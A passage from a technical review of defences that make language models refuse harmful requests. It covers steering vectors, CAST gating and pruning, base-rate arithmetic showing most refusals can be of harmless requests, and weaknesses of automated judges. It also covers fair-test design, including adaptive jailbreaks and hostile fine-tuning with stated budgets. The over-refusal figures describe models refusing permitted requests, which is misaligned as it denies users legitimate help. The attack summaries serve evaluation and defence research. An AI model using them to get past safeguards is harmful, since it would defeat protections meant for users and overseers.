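with $\hat r$ scaled to length 1. This typically reduced the effect on attack success by only 15% to 25%. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, the average change under one attack went from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The reduction is probably not just the result of a shorter vector. With a cosine of 0.3, removing the overlap shortens the vector by less than 5%. The overlap therefore seems to have some causal effect, but much less than the correlations suggest.

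Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining effect. Several directions may control refusal, so a vector can still affect it after losing its overlap with one of them. Later layers may also recreate the part they removed. In either case, overlap with a single refusal direction is a useful warning sign, but removing that overlap doesn't make a vector safe.

An operator who combines a safety gate with vectors for tone or personality should test the exact combination that users will get. These vectors could make the model more likely to comply and could also shift the activations that the gate reads. Li and colleagues tested only the effect on compliance, without a gate.

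### A million requests

Even when a model has a low over-refusal rate, most of its refusals can be of harmless requests, because harmless requests are far more common. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the small Qwen 1.5 model with CAST refused 90.7% of harmful requests and 2.2% of harmless ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At those rates, the model would refuse 907 harmful requests and 21,978 harmless ones, so about 96% of its refusals would be mistakes.

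In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ the refusal rate for harmful requests and $f$ the rate for harmless ones, then

$$\text{share of refusals that are mistaken} = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f + \pi d}.$$

The result depends heavily on $\pi$, which benchmarks don't measure:

| Harmful requests | Correct refusals per million | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Mistaken share of refusals |
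|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,070 | 930 | 21,780 | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 907 | 93 | 21,978 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91 | 9 | 21,998 | 99.6% |

The unmodified model already refused 45.8% of harmful requests and none of the 500 harmless ones in the test. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, CAST would therefore add 449 correct refusals and about 22,000 mistaken ones, or 49 harmless requests refused for each extra harmful one it stops. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. It could be worthwhile to block help with a biological weapon, but hardly to block a rude joke.

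For half of its refusals to be correct, the model could refuse only about one in 1,100 harmless requests. A second check can help a system reach a rate that low. Cunningham and colleagues tried a two-stage system on real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000.

The benchmark rates may not hold in real use. Real users ask harmless questions about medicine, security and crime that resemble harmful requests more than most Alpaca instructions do, which would raise the false-alarm rate. People with harmful aims may disguise their requests, which would lower detection. Even for Alpaca-like requests, the 2.2% false-alarm rate comes from 11 refusals among 500 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be between 1.1% and 3.9%. A trial on real traffic, in which the gate records its decisions without acting on them, would give a better estimate.

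### Scoring harmful answers

To check that a block prevents harm, testers need to judge what the model's answers contain as well as whether it refuses. When Orgad and colleagues ran a gradient-based attack on the two larger Qwen models, the models began to comply and then wrote about Marvel characters or fitness tips. A search for refusal phrases would have counted those answers as successful attacks. StrongREJECT, which also takes into account how specific and relevant an answer is, gave them average scores of only 0.049 and 0.026 on its scale from 0 to 1.

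An average score does not show how harm is distributed across answers. Under another attack that needs only a chat window, the unpruned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.139, but 20.9% of its answers scored above 0.3. Pruning lowered the average to 0.016 and the share above 0.3 to 2.0%. The share is more useful to a defender because one detailed answer can be more dangerous than many vague ones.

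Automated judges make different mistakes depending on what they were designed to detect. Orgad and colleagues compared three judges on an attack that uses a very long prompt full of harmful text. Phrase matching counted broken and off-topic text as successful attacks. Llama Guard 3, a harmful-content classifier, couldn't reliably distinguish new harmful answers from text the model had copied from the prompt. The researchers relied on StrongREJECT instead, though their fine-tuning experiment showed that it can also overrate answers that have the form of a harmful reply without the substance.

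Kasliwal and colleagues scored only whether the model refused. They told their language-model judge to count a request for clarification or a general explanation as an answer. That is sensible for measuring refusals, but a response can count as answering a harmful request without giving any harmful help. Li and colleagues had their judge, GPT-4o-mini, sort answers into safe, jailbroken and incomprehensible, which at least separates gibberish from successful attacks.

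A judge's mistakes matter most when real successes are rare. If a share $p$ of answers is truly harmful, and the judge recognises a share $s$ of those but wrongly flags a share $e$ of the rest, the measured rate is

$$m = ps + (1-p)e.$$

With $p = 2\%$, $s = 90\%$ and $e = 5\%$, the measured rate is 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the apparent successes are mistakes. Testers who know $s$ and $e$ can recover the true rate by calculating

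$$p = \frac{m - e}{s - e}.$$

To estimate $s$ and $e$, people have to label a sample of answers by hand, and they should do this separately for the original and defended models. A pruned or steered model writes more broken and evasive text, so the same judge may make more mistakes on it, and those extra mistakes don't cancel when testers compare the two models.

### What a fair test includes

Testers need harmful requests from categories that the developer didn't use to build the block. Otherwise, a good result may show only that the block works on familiar topics. The new requests should also come from a different collection, because prompts from one collection often share a style. Researchers also need to choose settings, such as the threshold, on data separate from the test set. If they try 20 thresholds and report the best result on the test set, they have fitted the block to that set.

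The harmless prompts should include near misses, which share a topic, wording or format with harmful requests. A gate that reacts to any mention of drugs would do well on general instructions but block a pharmacist's question about doses. Near misses in format matter just as much, because Bosco and Srinivasan's detectors learned to recognise the text wrapped around a request.

Repeating an experiment with several random seeds shows how much the result varies between runs, which a single run can't show. More test prompts can't replace more seeds, because a thousand prompts given to one edited model still test only that model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the largest Qwen model in the B-TAP experiments scored 0.071 lower for harmfulness with pruning than without. Across three runs, the standard deviations were 0.042 with pruning and 0.026 without. A standard t-test gives about an 8% chance of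 a gap at least this large if pruning had no effect, so three runs are too few to be confident that pruning helped.

A control edit shows whether the chosen components matter or whether any change of the same size would have the same effect. Testers can zero random weights with similar values as a control for pruning, or add a random vector of the same length as a control for steering. A random direction produced some refusals when Kompella and Mahajan tried one in Sarvam-30B, so only refusals above that rate are evidence that the harmfulness direction itself has an effect. Testers should also run the capability tests on the control, as was done for B-TAP.

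The test should also include an adaptive attack, and evaluators should report what access the attacker had, how many attempts they made and how often the same attack succeeded on the undefended model. If it rarely succeeded there, a low success rate against the block is weak evidence that the block works.

For models with public weights, testers should also state the fine-tuning budget, including the number of examples, the number of training steps, and how hard they searched for the best settings. Orgad and colleagues described their attack precisely enough for others to repeat it or extend it from 30 harmful examples to 300.

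### What small samples can show

Suppose a tester tries $n$ attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero. If it is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Trials with no success | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
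| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Many results in this field rest on samples as small as those near the top of the table. Ghosh and colleagues reduced unsafe answers to zero in three categories, but each category seems to have had about 40 questions, so the true rate in any of them could be as high as 7%. Bosco and Srinivasan's detector caught all 100 prompts tuned against it, but it could still miss 3% of such prompts.

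Even at a 3% success rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, so a cleverer attack that the tester didn't try could succeed more often.

To show with 95% confidence that a model refuses fewer than one in 1,100 harmless requests, a tester would need about 3,300 harmless prompts without a single refusal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two defences with over-refusal rates of 2% and 3%, a tester would need about 3,800 prompts for each, or somewhat fewer if both get the same prompts. The 500 harmless prompts common in these papers are enough to detect a defence that refuses 20% of them, but too few to reliably rank two defences that each refuse only a few percent.

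### Which studies ran which tests

The table compares five studies. A dash means that the study's main results include no such test.

| Test | Lee and colleagues: CAST | Zou and colleagues: rerouting | Sheng and colleagues: AlphaSteer | Orgad and colleagues: B-TAP | Kasliwal and colleagues: C-ΔΘ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | – | Knowledge, reasoning and conversation | Mathematics and general instructions | Seven kinds of ability | MMLU and GSM8K, two of six models |
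| Near-miss harmless prompts | – | Used in training | XSTest | Financial advice | – |
| Scoring of harmful requests | Refusal phrases | Harmfulness classifier | GPT-4o | StrongREJECT | Refusal only |
| Held-out categories of harm | Four topics | Trained on one category at a time | – | Five categories, overlaps removed | Each edit tested on the other categories |
| Several seeds | – | – | – | Three | One seed |
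| Control edit | – | – | – | Random and next-ranked weights | Lowest-scored components |
| Attacks through prompts | – | Yes | Seven known attacks | Yes | – |
| White-box or adaptive attack | – | White-box, but a later attack did better | – | Gradient attack on pruned Llama | – |
| Hostile fine-tuning, with budget | – | – | – | 30 harmful examples | – |
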